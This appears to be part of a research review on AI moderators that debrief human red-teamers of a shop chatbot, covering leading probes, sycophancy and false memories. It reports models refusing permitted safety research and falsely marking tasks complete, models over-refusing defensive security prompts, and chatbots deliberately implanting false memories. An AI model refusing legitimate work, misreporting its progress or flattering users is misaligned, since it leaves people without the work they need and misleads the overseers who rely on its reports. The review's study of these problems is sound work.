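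Whether people speak or type can by itself greatly affect the length of their answers. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) found that across 252 AI-led interviews, people who spoke used 236 per cent more words than people who typed, but their answers yielded only 28 per cent more themes. Both groups rated themselves about equally willing to open up, although 55 per cent of participants would have preferred to type, for comfort and privacy. A red team that switched from typed chats with human interviewers to spoken interviews with an AI would therefore get much longer reports, and could easily credit the AI with an improvement that came from letting people speak.

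### Anthropic Interviewer

The largest interview projects of this kind come from Anthropic, an AI developer whose own model, Claude, asks people about AI. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a first test with 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 from creative occupations and 125 scientists. Anthropic recruited them through crowdworker platforms, and Claude interviewed each for 10 to 15 minutes about using AI at work.

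Claude's instructions included the research goals and hypotheses about each group. Claude used the goals to draft questions, which human researchers then reviewed. For the general workforce, the goal was to learn "how individuals integrate AI tools into their professional workflows", which assumes that they do. Clever Hans's questioners could give away an answer only when they knew it, and Claude's instructions gave it at least a rough idea of the expected answers. Claude could therefore have steered participants, but there is no evidence that it did. Anthropic listed demand characteristics as a limitation, because participants knew that an AI was interviewing them about their use of AI.

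In the interviews, 65 per cent of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, meaning that they worked with it on a task, and 35 per cent as automation, meaning that it did the task for them. In Anthropic's earlier analysis of actual conversations with Claude, 47 per cent of tasks were augmentation and 49 per cent automation. People may have exaggerated their own part when an AI asked, but the difference between these figures does not establish that.

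However, the first figure counts people by their main use and the second counts tasks, so the two could differ even if nobody exaggerated. Suppose that 100 people each use AI for ten tasks. If 65 of them work with the AI on six tasks and the other 35 do so on two, then 65 per cent of people mainly use AI for augmentation, but only 46 per cent of tasks are augmentation (460 of 1,000).

Anthropic offers further explanations. The people it interviewed may differ from the Claude users in the earlier analysis, and they may use other companies' models for some tasks. Users may also rework Claude's output after the chat ends, so a conversation that looks like automation can be part of a collaboration. People may also see their work as more collaborative than it is, in which case they would say the same to a human interviewer or on a paper form. Anthropic had no comparison group, so it could not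 separate out an interviewer effect. It would have needed to assign similar people at random to Claude and to another questioner.

On a scale of 1 to 7, 97.6 per cent of participants rated their satisfaction with the interviews at 5 or more, and 99.12 per cent would recommend the format. In another project, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents who knew that they were talking to an AI rated it as polite and impartial. But these ratings don't show whether the AI influenced people's answers, because a leading question can be pleasant and people cannot know what they would have told another interviewer. They may also have given high ratings out of politeness.

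Anthropic then used the tool on a much larger scale, inviting Claude users in December 2025 to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. The resulting study, *What 81,000 people want from AI*, covered 159 countries and 70 languages. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, object that Anthropic did not publish the prompts or hypotheses that guided the follow-up questions. They add that lacking a life history does not make an AI interviewer neutral, because a model can reflect the worldview of its training data and developers.

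Cotter and colleagues also argue that only humans can do this kind of research properly, because an AI cannot share experiences with participants or reflect on its own assumptions. Red-teaming depends less on these abilities, since a transcript can show that the chatbot invented a rule even if the moderator didn't understand how the tester felt. The objection about undisclosed prompts applies fully, because without the moderator's instructions, a reader of the shop's results can't tell whether testers raised refunds themselves or the moderator was looking for them. Interviewing 81,000 people does not solve this, as a larger sample reduces chance error but not any bias common to all the interviews.

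### What this predicts for red-teamers

All of this evidence comes from experiments, surveys and interviews with people who were not red-teaming. The following are therefore predictions about testers, not findings:

| What the tester believes | Predicted behaviour | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The moderator and the chatbot belong together | Softer criticism | "A bit short" instead of "rude to me when I wrote in dialect" |
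| The moderator is assessing the tester | A display of easy successes | Five invented refund rules and no attempt at anything harder |
| Nobody is judging the tester | Franker reports of embarrassing failures | "I believed the refund rule until I checked" |
| A machine's questions matter less | Skipped questions and thin explanations | A transcript with no note on why the answer was wrong |

The prediction of softer criticism is the least certain because the replication failed. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Sepulvado, 2026) provides more recent evidence of a related habit. In its web survey experiment with 1,800 people, respondents sometimes went along with a chatbot's classification of their answers, which slightly increased the number of wrong classifications. Testers might likewise let the moderator file a dialect problem under "tone" because correcting the label seems unnecessary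 or rude.

Testers may feel assessed even if the moderator never mentions assessment. Several students Zhang and colleagues interviewed brought up job interviews unprompted, although the researchers had told them there were no right answers. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) reports on a study which found that AI interviews change how job candidates behave and that the AI cannot tell when they exaggerate. A tester who wants to look competent has a reason to collect obvious successes, which would lower t for dialect as well as r.

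Greater frankness and softer criticism could both affect the same report. To describe the dialect problem, a tester may have to reveal something personal ("this is how I write at home") and also criticise the chatbot. In the earlier hypothetical example, r for dialect was 0.6, and 20 sessions had a 29 per cent chance of producing no report of the problem. If politeness lowered r to 0.4, that chance would rise to 44 per cent, and if frankness raised r to 0.8, it would fall to 19 per cent. Testers reveal nothing embarrassing when they report an invented refund rule that fooled nobody, so being franker with a machine about embarrassing subjects would make little difference to those reports.

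## How follow-up questions change what testers report

After a session with the shop's chatbot, a tester says, "It was a bit short with me the second time." The remark could refer to an unfriendly tone, an unhelpful answer or the dialect problem, and the moderator's next question may determine which of these gets recorded. Follow-up questions therefore mainly affect r, the chance that an exposed failure gets recorded. They can also produce reports of failures that never happened, if the tester agrees to something the moderator suggested. The experiments on this come from surveys and memory research, and none involved red-teamers.

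Sepulvado and other NORC researchers, who tested chatbot-written probes in their survey of 1,800 people, distinguish three types of probe. An elaboration probe asks for more detail or for reasons. A relevance probe asks the person to rephrase an answer that is unclear or off the subject. A confirmation probe tells the person how the chatbot classified the answer and asks whether that is right. The first two can be neutral or leading, depending on the wording, but a confirmation probe always proposes an answer.

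### How a language model produces a probe

An AI moderator generates each question from all the text it has received, which normally includes the operators' instructions, the interview guide and the transcript so far. A word from any of these can end up in the question, even if the tester never used it.

The NORC survey used a commercial system called SmartProbe, built on a descendant of GPT-3. As Sepulvado explains in an appendix, a small classifier first checks whether an answer is relevant and specific enough. The language model then receives the original question, the answer, the classifier's results and an instruction to write a follow-up. It generates several candidates, which the system screens for clarity, safety and relevance and then ranks. If none is good enough, the system uses a standard backup question.

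The appendix gives the example of someone who describes their occupation as "I work in a lab." The classifier marks this as relevant but not specific. The prompt can also include a target category, in this case "Medical or Scientific Occupations", which is in effect a guess about the answer. A model given this guess might ask, "What kind of medical research do you do?", and someone who develops photographs would have to correct it. Asking "What do you do in the lab?" would avoid this problem. A red-teaming moderator might similarly receive the shop's list of known failure types. If the list includes "tone" but not dialect, the model is likely to treat "a bit short" as a remark about tone.

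A leading probe often assumes something the respondent hasn't said. When one respondent named *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* as their main sources of news, SmartProbe asked why they preferred these to others. The respondent had not mentioned a preference, and people may read a newspaper only because someone at home buys it. Asking a respondent to confirm a summary ("So the tone was the problem?") has a similar effect, because agreeing takes less effort than explaining what is wrong with the summary.

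Praise can show people which answers the moderator favors. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) includes several transcripts of AI interviews about politics. In one, the interviewer answered a complaint about illegal immigration with "Those are valid points." If a red-teaming moderator replies "Great catch!" to a report of an invented refund rule but "Thanks, noted" to a remark about dialect, it may get more reports about refunds.

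A moderator can also steer what testers report by asking more questions about some answers than about others, even if every question is neutral. Suppose a tester's remark about the dialect problem leads to a usable report 80 per cent of the time if the moderator follows it up and 40 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If the moderator follows up half of these remarks, r is 0.6, as in the earlier example (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4). If it never follows them up because they sound like complaints about tone, r falls to 0.4, the same as in the earlier example of testers who soften their criticism.

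SmartProbe largely avoided this unevenness by following up on almost every answer. In the group that received elaboration and relevance probes, it probed at least 96 per cent of the answers to each question, and it could ask only one probe per question. A moderator that decides how long to stay on each subject can be much more uneven.

### The same debrief with neutral and leading probes

Suppose the tester asked the shop's chatbot about a late parcel twice, first in the standard language and then in dialect. The first reply included a tracking link, while the second only told the customer to wait. Two moderators hear the same opening remark, "It was a bit short with me the second time", and each asks three probes with the same purposes:

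| Purpose of the probe | Neutral version | Tester's answer | Leading version | Tester's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get more detail | "What was the second reply like?" | "It just told me to wait. The first one gave me a tracking link." | "What was unfriendly about its tone?" | "It sounded a bit cold, I suppose." |
| Find a possible cause | "What, if anything, did you do differently the second time?" | "I wrote the way I talk at home." | "Was it because you had already asked the same thing?" | "Could be." |
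| Agree on the finding | "How would you describe the problem?" | "It's less helpful when I write in dialect." | "So it gets a little unfriendly when customers repeat themselves?" | "Yes, more or less." |

The neutral version would produce a record such as "Left out the tracking link when the customer wrote in dialect; repeat to check." The leading version would produce "Slightly unfriendly when a customer repeats a question; low severity." The tester answers honestly in both versions, but in the leading one, no question naturally prompts them to mention dialect.

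A leading question can also exaggerate the dialect problem. If the moderator asks, "Did it treat you worse because of your dialect?", the tester may say yes based on two replies, although chatbots often answer the same question differently by chance. The neutral record is better because it describes what happened and leaves the cause open until someone repeats the test.

The chat log contains both replies, so anyone who compares them can see the missing link. But a company with hundreds of findings will probably not reread the log to correct one labelled "slightly unfriendly; low severity".

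### Suggestions from human interviewers

Human interviewers also ask leading follow-up questions, or probes. *Suggestive Interviewer Behaviour in Surveys* (Smit, Dijkstra and van der Zouwen, 1997) examined 317 transcribed exchanges that included probing and found suggestive probes in nearly a quarter of them. These were typically yes/no questions that contained a possible answer. In one interview, a respondent said of their income, "it's not easy but I am not complaining either." The interviewer told them to choose between "dissatisfied" and "very dissatisfied", then asked whether they were dissatisfied because they had a hard time making ends meet. The respondent agreed that their pension did not make them rich.

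To measure the effect of such behaviour, the researchers had ten interviewers visit 235 people aged 55 to 89 in a small Dutch town. The interviewers asked whether people had had to adapt to getting older, waited for a first reaction, and then offered some of the five possible answers. One group heard three options close to their first reaction, always including "now and then", and 46 per cent chose "now and then". Another group heard only "often" or only "not often", depending on their first reaction, and 19 per cent answered "now and then". In the first group, 6 per cent answered "not often", compared with 25 per cent in the second.

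The interviewers then probed for reasons. Some asked neutral questions, while others asked about money or about contact with family and friends. Afterwards, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much growing older had affected various parts of their lives. The median rating for social contacts was 15 after neutral probes but 50 after probes about family and friends. Probes about money made no difference, with a median of 10 in both groups.

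The probes alone may not explain the jump from 15 to 50. Each interviewer used only one version of the interview, so the three or four people who conducted each version could have influenced the ratings in other ways. The group with probes about social contacts had also heard a different version of the question about ageing. Smit and colleagues note that earlier research disagreed too. A 1965 experiment found no more distortion in answers to leading questions than to other questions, and a 1970 experiment found that directive questions could help people report controversial behaviour. Similarly, a tester embarrassed about believing an invented refund rule might find it easier to answer "Did you believe it at first?" than to volunteer that they did.

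This result matters most for severity ratings. If a moderator asks three questions about a refund problem and then asks the tester to rate every problem from the session, the tester may rate the refund problem higher because it is fresh in their mind. The chat log cannot show whether the higher rating is justified, because it records what the chatbot wrote and not how much harm those replies might do.

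### More detail, and too much agreement

The NORC experiment shows what AI probes can add when they aren't designed to mislead. In July 2024, Sepulvado and colleagues randomly assigned people to a survey with no probes, one with confirmation probes, or one with elaboration and relevance probes. The questions covered the country's most important problem, the economy, and respondents' main news source and occupation.

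Elaboration and relevance probes made answers to the two opinion questions much more detailed. Human coders rated more of the answers as specific and as giving reasons, with average increases of roughly 35 to 50 percentage points, but the answers were no more relevant or complete. People also wrote more words, though their wording was no more distinct from other people's. *From Prompts to Probes*, a smaller experiment with 151 people, found that follow-ups tailored to the previous answer produced longer and thematically richer responses.

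This detail is useful to a red team if it includes the wording of an attack or the reason a reply was harmful. But a longer account of an invented refund rule is still one finding, so longer reports don't necessarily mean testers found more types of failure.

Probing lengthened the median interview from 2.4 minutes to 3.3 with confirmation probes and 4.5 with elaboration and relevance probes. According to the appendix, 43 people dropped out of the group without probes, 64 out of the group with confirmation probes and 88 out of the group with elaboration and relevance probes. (The main text links the 88 to confirmation probes, but the researchers' own analysis shows a clear increase in drop-outs only with elaboration and relevance probes.) Among people who finished, those who were probed rated the survey only slightly less favourably. Testers are less likely to leave a paid session, but if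 its length is fixed, debriefing leaves less time for new attacks. Thorough probing could therefore raise r for the failures a tester has already found and lower t for the rest.

Confirmation probes caused a different problem. The chatbot said how it had interpreted an answer and asked, "Is that correct?" Respondents nearly always said yes, while human coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with the chatbot less often:

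| Subject of the question | Chatbot's labels that respondents confirmed | Chatbot's labels that coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reasons for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Main source of news | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

The average gap is about 19 percentage points. The researchers attribute it to acquiescence, the tendency to say yes to survey questions regardless of their content. Part of the gap may also arise because respondents know what they meant, while coders see only what they wrote. But respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5 per cent of the time, whereas coders used it for 10 to 40 per cent of answers. Many people seem to have accepted a label that was roughly right instead of saying that none fitted.

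Despite the wrong labels, the overall pattern of survey answers remained similar to the coders', and people who rejected a label often chose a closely related one. Confusing "inflation" with "jobs" may not matter much in a survey. But in red-teaming, "tone" and "worse service to dialect speakers" could also look closely related, and the shop might ignore the first and urgently fix the second. New failure types are especially at risk of being mislabeled, because the existing list has no label for them.

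This result probably applies to testers more directly than the other survey results on probes. Testers normally choose a category when they write up a finding, and a chat log does little to prevent a wrong choice, because the tester and the moderator can agree on exactly what the chatbot wrote and still give it the wrong label. A specialist who cares about the result may object more often than a survey respondent with nothing at stake, but nobody has measured the difference. Newer models may also suggest better labels than SmartProbe did, which would leave fewer mistakes for people to accept.

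### Why neutral questions can still change answers

A moderator that asks no leading questions may still change what people say. In December 2024, Austin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,243 people in the United States to five groups and asked them about immigration and tariffs. The first group answered only closed questions, with seven options from one extreme to the other. The second also answered a fixed follow-up, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" The third answered the closed questions and then had a follow-up interview with an AI. The fourth had the AI interview before the closed questions, and the fifth had only the AI interview at this stage. Later in the survey, everyone answered the closed questions, the first four groups for the second time.

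The AI interviewer's prompt instructed it not to ask leading questions, to ask no more than three follow-ups, to probe for specific reasons and to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments. AI interviews produced more than twice as many words as the fixed follow-up and about 0.7 more reasons per issue.

They also made people's closed answers less stable. People who had an AI interview after answering closed questions were 13 percentage points more likely to change their answer on immigration, and 8 points more likely on tariffs, than people who answered only closed questions. On average, their answers moved away from the neutral midpoint by 0.064 of a step on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. These shifts are small. A shift of 0.064 is equivalent to one person in 16 moving one step towards an extreme while everyone else stays put.

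The fixed "why" question had similar but weaker effects. It made people 6 points more likely to change their answer on immigration and 3 points more likely on tariffs. It also moved answers away from the midpoint by 0.057 on immigration and 0.024 on tariffs, although neither shift was clearly different from zero. On immigration, the AI interview pushed people towards the extremes hardly more than the fixed question did. This suggests that much of the effect comes from having to give reasons, whoever or whatever asks.

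A common explanation in survey research is that people do not have a finished opinion on every subject. When asked a question, they recall a few relevant considerations and judge from those. If then asked why, they search for more, and they may mainly look for reasons that support the answer they just gave. Those reasons are the easiest to remember the next time the question comes up. Austin and colleagues suggest that the interviews may have started this process, which political theorists call "deliberation within".

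Suppose a tester rates the dialect problem 3 out of 5. The moderator asks, "Why did you choose that rating?", and the tester thinks of an elderly relative who writes only in dialect and would never get the tracking link. When the moderator asks for the rating again, the tester says 4. The second rating may well be better, because the tester has thought about who would be harmed. But if the moderator asks "why" only about refunds, the shop will compare a considered rating for refunds with a quick one for dialect.

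An AI interview can also shift people's answers when it comes before the closed question. On immigration, people who had the interview first were slightly more supportive of letting undocumented immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale. The interview had no such effect on answers about tariffs. The direction of any change may therefore depend on the subject, which makes it hard to correct for afterwards.

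Some of these changes could have come from questions that were less neutral than the prompt required. A language model checked the transcripts and found that the interviewer broke the prompt's rules in about half of the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once. It flagged pushback against respondents' opinions in only about 5 per cent. Four participants complained that the interviewer was biased, but the researchers saw no sign of bias when they read those interviews.

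The published transcripts leave a little more room for doubt. One participant answered only "crimes", and the interviewer asked about "the correlation you see between crime rates and undocumented immigrants", though the participant had mentioned neither rates nor a correlation. This was also the interviewer's fourth follow-up, when the limit was three. Another participant strongly opposed legal status, and the interviewer asked twice whether there might be exceptions. Each question is reasonable by itself, and the prompt had told the model to find out how open people were to other arguments. But someone who has just said no may take the repeated question as a sign that no was the wrong answer. A count of leading questions could miss this because it would treat each question separately.

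### False memories and the chat log

Suggestive questions may change what people remember as well as what they say. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. The estimates averaged 40.8 miles per hour when the question used the verb "smashed" and 31.8 when it used "contacted". A single verb can have a large influence when people have little idea of the right answer, as these students did. Their average estimate for one crash staged at 20 miles per hour was 37.7, higher than for one of the crashes at 40.

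The students might have used the verb as a hint for their guess. To find out whether the verb also affected memory, Loftus and Palmer showed another film to 150 students and asked them a week later whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Of the 50 students who had read "smashed" in the earlier question about speed, 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed. The researchers concluded that the students had combined the film and the question into one memory.

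Demand characteristics offer a partly different explanation, which is that some people may report a suggested detail to be cooperative, not because they remember it. *The misinformation effect* (2026), which repeated and extended a related experiment from 1978, found that misleading information had a robust effect and that demand effects accounted for part of it. The shop gets a wrong report in either case, but the difference matters if somebody interviews the tester again, since a tester who was only being cooperative could still give the correct account.

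Chatbots entered this line of research with Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. One group then answered no questions before the memory test. The others answered 25 questions, five of which contained false details, in an online form, from a chatbot with a fixed script, or from a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The table gives the share of the five false details that people accepted in a test later in the session and again after a week:

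| How people answered questions about the video | Same session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The researchers had instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to describe false answers as "in line with the evidence" and often to add supporting details. One question falsely implied that the robbers had come by car, when they had walked. After a participant agreed, the chatbot praised their attention to detail and said that a camera had probably filmed the vehicle. Another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match the records, and the participant later reported seeing one.

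The comments seem to have had more effect than the chat format. The GPT-4 chatbot produced significantly more false memories than the scripted chatbot or the online form, which did not differ significantly from each other. After a week, the gap between the GPT-4 group and the group with no questions shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16, because people in the latter group began to accept more false details. The experiment is still useful evidence of how people react when a confident questioner confirms a mistake, but as evidence about models it is mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is old and was following instructions.

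The same research group got a similar result in a second experiment. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading chatbot had the strongest effect on false memories. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that it also lowered people's confidence in things they remembered correctly, and that the study tested only immediate recall. The chatbot again misled people on purpose, and a repeat by the same group is weaker support than one by independent researchers.

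Unlike witnesses to a robbery, who cannot replay it, testers can reread what the chatbot said. If a moderator asks about "the 14-day limit the chatbot mentioned" and the chatbot mentioned no such limit, a tester can find the mistake in seconds by checking the log. False memories of the target's words should therefore be a much smaller problem in red-teaming than in witness interviews, provided that the tester or a reviewer checks the original log and not just the moderator's summary of it.

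The log doesn't show what reply the tester expected, whether they believed an invented rule, or why they abandoned one idea for another. Suppose a tester sent a single message in dialect and moved on because time was short. A few days later the moderator asks, "You stopped testing dialect because the replies were fine, didn't you?" If the tester says yes, an unfinished test will go on record as evidence that the chatbot handles dialect well, and nothing in the log will contradict the tester's answer.

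## Failures a moderator may avoid, misjudge or leave out

Even without asking leading questions, a moderator can miss a failure by never asking about it. Some omissions are accidental, and another session may make up for them. Others may come from the moderator's training and would keep affecting the same types of failure. The moderator might avoid harmful subjects, share the target's errors, accept a tester's explanation too readily or pursue the wrong leads. The evidence comes from models doing related work, not from AI moderators working with human red-teamers.

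### Questions about harmful material

Suppose a tester gets the shop's chatbot to reveal a customer's address by posing as the customer's worried husband. The log records what the tester wrote, but the shop also needs to know why the tester expected the trick to work and who else might try it. Developers train models not to help people obtain private information, and a question about how an attack works can look like a request for help with one. A moderator might therefore refuse to discuss the attack, or ask something milder, such as "How did you feel about that reply?", and change the subject.

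Models have refused legitimate work for similar reasons. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (AISI is the AI Security Institute), Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, for example work to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. They refused far fewer tasks with ordinary aims, such as improving a model's maths. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

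Sonnet 4.5 also refused a real request from the researchers to format text because it described their test scenarios. The model objected to helping with research that involved deception or measured harmful capabilities. A moderator that writes up red-teaming findings handles similar text.

Some refusals were harder to notice. When the models worked without a user, they had a tool for reporting a task complete, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often used it without attempting the task. Similarly, a moderator that keeps its own checklist could tick off "privacy" after one harmless question.

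In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of them. The count includes polite deflections and vague general advice, which a busy tester might not recognise as refusals. The models refused 30.5 per cent of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 per cent of the rest.

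The models seemed more likely to refuse when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8 per cent of prompts that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6 per cent of those that did not. The students who mentioned it may have had more sensitive tasks, but removing the statement from their prompts cut the refusal rate to 13.7 per cent. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models associate such statements with attackers, who often claim to be security researchers. A line about "approved red-teaming" in the moderator's instructions could therefore make the moderator more likely to refuse.

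Refusals may no longer be a serious problem with newer models. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* found almost no refusals from Claude Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7 in a later round of tests with 297 scenarios. The full paper by Kirk, Souly and colleagues also reports that all the models sometimes completed tasks only partially. An incomplete debrief is harder to spot than a refusal because the transcript still contains questions and answers.

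A separate safety filter may interrupt a moderator model that would otherwise have continued. Anthropic checks everything its Fable models read, including files and search results. If a check blocks a request in one of its apps, an Opus model answers instead and handles the rest of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, similar switching applies to Opus 5 and 5.5, and the company asks users to report legitimate security work that keeps triggering it. A tester who pastes in a harmful reply from the target could therefore get a different moderator during the debrief.

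A switch to another model may be easy to miss afterwards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded these switches in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Through Anthropic's programming interface, which most evaluators used, a blocked prompt got no answer unless they had set up a replacement model. These filters can be improved, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a retrained one that blocks many fewer harmless biology requests than the original.

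Operators can also cause avoidance through the prompt. *SparkMe* (2026) reproduces the instructions for an AI interviewer called InterviewGPT, which include "avoid direct questions on intimate topics". That is considerate in a survey about work, but a moderator with the same instruction might not ask about the worried husband. Anyone who reads the prompt can find this cause, but the effects of training only show up in behaviour, for instance if a moderator asks fewer specific questions about the leaked address than about an equally serious refund error.

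### Errors that the moderator and the target share

A moderator has to recognise a bad reply before it can ask about it. If the moderator and the target come from the same developer, similar training may have given both models the same standard for a good reply, so the moderator may accept the target's bad ones. These errors can be hard to detect by testing the moderator alone.

Suppose the moderator and the target each misjudge 100 of 1,000 customer conversations. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misjudge about ten of the same conversations, and the moderator will miss about 10 per cent of the target's failures. If half of their mistakes overlap, it will miss 50 per cent, even though it is right 90 per cent of the time in both cases.

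An experiment with deliberately altered models suggests that such blind spots are possible. The MINT Research newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes work by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal signals. The researchers built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it had inherited but detected the other. The same pattern appeared with 20 models that had each learned a secret word.

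The experiment is fairly similar to having a moderator that shares the target's habits, but the researchers planted the habits deliberately, and the oracles read internal signals instead of conversations. It is therefore better evidence that a blind spot can pass from one model to another than of how often this would affect a debrief.

Models from different developers may share some errors, including errors about dialect. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which language models gave speakers of African American English more negative stereotypes, less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements than speakers of Standard American English. A moderator with a similar bias might find nothing wrong with a curt reply to a customer who writes in dialect.

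Models also seem to share some preferences about what to investigate. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal and current results and asked them to choose the next direction. When the models disagreed with the researchers who had done the original work, they sometimes agreed with one another. Using a moderator from a different company may therefore remove only some of the shared errors.

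A model used as a judge may also show self-preference, giving higher marks to its own writing or to text that resembles it. The tests by Souly and colleagues offer a little reassurance about favouritism in general. Overall, models refused to help with research that would change them as often as they refused to help with research that would change a different model. But a model could treat both cases alike when deciding whether to help and still score its own replies too highly.

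Shared errors should matter less when the moderator can check a reply against a document. If it has the shop's refund policy, it can identify an invented rule even if it would have invented the same one. It has no such document for the dialect problem.

### When the moderator accepts the tester's explanation

Testers sometimes talk themselves out of a finding. A tester who wrote to the model in dialect might say, "It was a bit short with me, but I'd written it sloppily, so maybe that's fair." If the moderator agrees, they move on and the dialect problem goes unrecorded. An AI moderator might agree because language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user seems to think. In the NORC survey, people accepted a chatbot's labels too easily, and a moderator that agrees here makes the same mistake with the tester's label.

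*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) measured this tendency by asking 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Stating a choice first, as in "I've settled on Luna," and then asking whether it was the better one raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh tested both options in every decision, so a model's preference for one option could not explain the result.

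The user's apparent confidence also affected the answers:

| Form of the question | Average share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |

Many newer models agreed less when the user added "right?", possibly because developers have trained them to resist such questions. The same models still gave in when users added "maybe?" or simply stated their choice. This could make an AI moderator less reliable on subtle failures, since testers are more likely to be tentative about a slightly unhelpful reply than about an invented refund rule.

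The effect of "maybe?" probably comes partly from its meaning, because a model can reasonably agree that either name might be better. These were also one-word answers to questions with no correct answer. A moderator can consult the log or ask an open question, so it could agree with testers much less often than these figures suggest.

How easily a model gives way also depends on the kind of pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had eleven models judge short moral stories and then replied to their answers with scripted objections. Some objections stated the opposite opinion, while others only challenged the answer. Compared with no objection, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points after the opinion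 and 22 after the challenge. A moderator that does well on one test of sycophancy may therefore do badly on another.

The models were most easily swayed when they were already unsure. The opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own answers were fairly evenly split than on stories where it always gave the same answer. The dialect problem will probably be uncertain at first, because the tester has seen only two replies. However, Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdict under this kind of pressure, even when it was unsure.

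Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put questions about legal texts to five older models in several forms, including "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" In English, the models leaned towards "no" under nearly every wording, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement, while German and Polish showed no clear pattern. This counts against a general habit of agreement. But if the moderator's software asks a model after each answer whether the tester has described a problem, a bias towards "no" could also make it miss a failure.

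A sycophantic moderator could also inflate findings. If a tester insists that a harmless reply is outrageous, the moderator may record it with a high severity rating. Whether the moderator overstates or understates failures then depends on what testers believe, and it would be most likely to understate or omit those that testers themselves tend to excuse, such as curt replies to their own dialect.

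### Choosing which lead to pursue

Suppose a tester mentions an invented refund rule, a wrong delivery date and the short reply, but the session has time for only one follow-up. Asking about the refund rule would give a quick result, so it seems a sensible choice. To choose the short reply, the moderator would have to recognize that an unclear remark might lead to something more important.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides indirect evidence by testing whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were strongly confident.

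Claude Fable 5, the best model tested by August 2026, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of pairs. Most models were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77 per cent. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5's result is only weak evidence that it can tell good proposals from bad ones.

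The human figure is inflated, though, because the selection favoured clear cases. Before the discussions, and without that selection, estimated agreement between researchers was only 53 per cent. A single human moderator who has to decide in a few seconds might also choose inconsistently. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the humans nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

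Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, scoring 69 per cent. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A moderator with this habit would favour leads that fit its interview guide, so in a debrief about refunds and privacy it would treat the comment "a bit short" as a digression.

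Other tests suggest that models are unreliable at such choices. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested how well 14 models chose between ways to continue engineering and research tasks. Average accuracy ranged from 36 to 58 per cent across the four types of question, and research questions were not always harder. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites a study which found that language models probe too little for personal examples and individual motives. It also cites two studies in which AI follow-ups added depth, and another in which the system prompt greatly changed the interviewer's behaviour.

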